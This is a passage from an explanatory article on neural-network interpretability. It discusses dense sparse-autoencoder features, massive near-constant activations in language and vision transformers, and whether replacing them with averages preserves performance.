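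Only three of the 32,000 entries fired across the whole dataset. They indicate whether a token is on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the image, and they activate fairly weakly. Fel and colleagues conclude that DINOv2's representations are partly dense. Another entry fires on the class token of every image and on no other token, so it is sparse across tokens and dense across images.

### Very large, near-constant activations

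Some activations are nearly the same for every input, so they carry almost no information about it, but removing them can still destroy a network's performance. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found a few activations that are thousands of times larger than the rest. In the language model LLaMA2-7B, the largest reached about 2,600 and varied by only about 6% over 100 texts, while the median was 0.2. These activations occur in two fixed channels, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break, so they are present in every text but on very few tokens.

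The researchers set these activations to zero in one layer, or replaced each with its average over many texts. The table shows perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests.

| Change | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
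| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting the same number of ordinary activations to zero did no harm. The model therefore depends on the massive activations being there, but not on how they vary, so they act like a constant bias.

The attention mechanism seems to use the constant. A token's attention weights must add up to 1, so the model must distribute that weight even when no other token is relevant. Much of it goes to the tokens with massive activations, which then add nearly the same vector to every token. When Sun, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-2, a small language model, explicit constants for this purpose, it performed as well as before and developed no massive activations.

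They also found massive activations in large versions of CLIP and DINOv2, but not in a third vision transformer. In CLIP, setting the two largest to zero lowered ImageNet accuracy significantly, but replacing them with their averages hardly changed it. In versions of DINOv2 with registers, replacing all register activations in every layer with their averages changed ImageNet accuracy by at most 0.2 points.

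This seems to conflict with Fel and colleagues, who found hundreds of entries that fire only on registers and respond to properties such as lighting and motion blur. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) also describes earlier evidence that patch tokens with unusually large activations hold information about the whole image. These findings can all be true if registers carry image-specific information that ImageNet classification doesn't need but other tasks, such as sorting photos by lighting, might.

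Later experiments tested whether networks need massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trained language models with 7 billion parameters and changed how the models normalise activations. The largest activation fell from 3,818 to between 92 and 520, while perplexity went from 10.1 to between 9.8 and 10.0. So a trained network can collapse without its massive activations even though a similar network with different normalisation never needs them. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, found that the affected channels change with the random seed and that the peak size is roughly proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the strength of weight decay, a training rule that shrinks weights. An activation's size is therefore a poor guide to what its channel represents.

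Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, propose that a large constant input may also make a network harder to fool with small, deliberate changes to an image. A ReLU unit whose inputs sum to 0.1 can switch off after a tiny change to the image. If a large constant input raises the sum to 10, the same change leaves the unit on, so fewer units switch on or off when the image changes slightly. In a small vision transformer, setting the four largest activations to zero lowered accuracy from 71.9% to 59.4%, and the share of predictions that survived deliberate changes fell from 39.8% to 21.9%. Zeroing four random activations had little effect. The experiment didn't test replacing the largest activations with their average values, so it can't show whether the constant alone was enough.

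### When is it safe to discard a dense feature?

Replacing a feature with its average is a better test of what it contributes than setting it to zero. If performance stays the same, an engineer can replace the feature with a constant, and a researcher looking for information about the input can ignore it. In the language models above, replacing massive activations with their averages didn't change performance, but replacing some of the entropy latents with a constant changed the model's predictions. Neither result follows from how often the feature fires.

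A density cut-off is also unreliable because density depends on the autoencoder. With an average of eight active entries per token, fewer than 80 entries can each fire on more than 10% of tokens, however many dense signals the network has. With an average of 32, the limit would be 320. DINOv2's dictionary could therefore have contained only a few dense entries.

How dense a feature appears also depends on the size of the dictionary. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) trained autoencoders on points around a circle, a simple model of a feature that is always present but varies continuously, such as hue. In larger dictionaries, each latent covered a smaller arc of the circle. If two latents fire at every point, each latent has a density of 50% in a dictionary of four and 8% in a dictionary of 24, so the same feature would count as dense only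 in the smaller dictionary.

The choice of training tokens can also affect density. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports slightly denser latents in autoencoders trained only on registers or on patch tokens with very large activations than in those trained on all tokens. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found that latents aligned with the main direction of variation persisted across dictionary sizes and sparsity settings, so not every dense latent depends on these choices. But they sorted latents into kinds for only one dictionary size and one sparsity setting per layer.

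Nearly all of this evidence comes from transformers, and some of the mechanisms wouldn't carry over to ordinary convolutional networks. ResNet-50 has no attention weights that must add up to 1, and it doesn't rescale each image's activations to a fixed length before its final layer. Fahradyan and colleagues observed very large activations that grew gradually from layer to layer in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, but didn't remove them. The test that worked on language models would be easy to repeat on convolutional networks by replacing a channel that fires on nearly every image with its average activation and measuring which classes lose accuracy.
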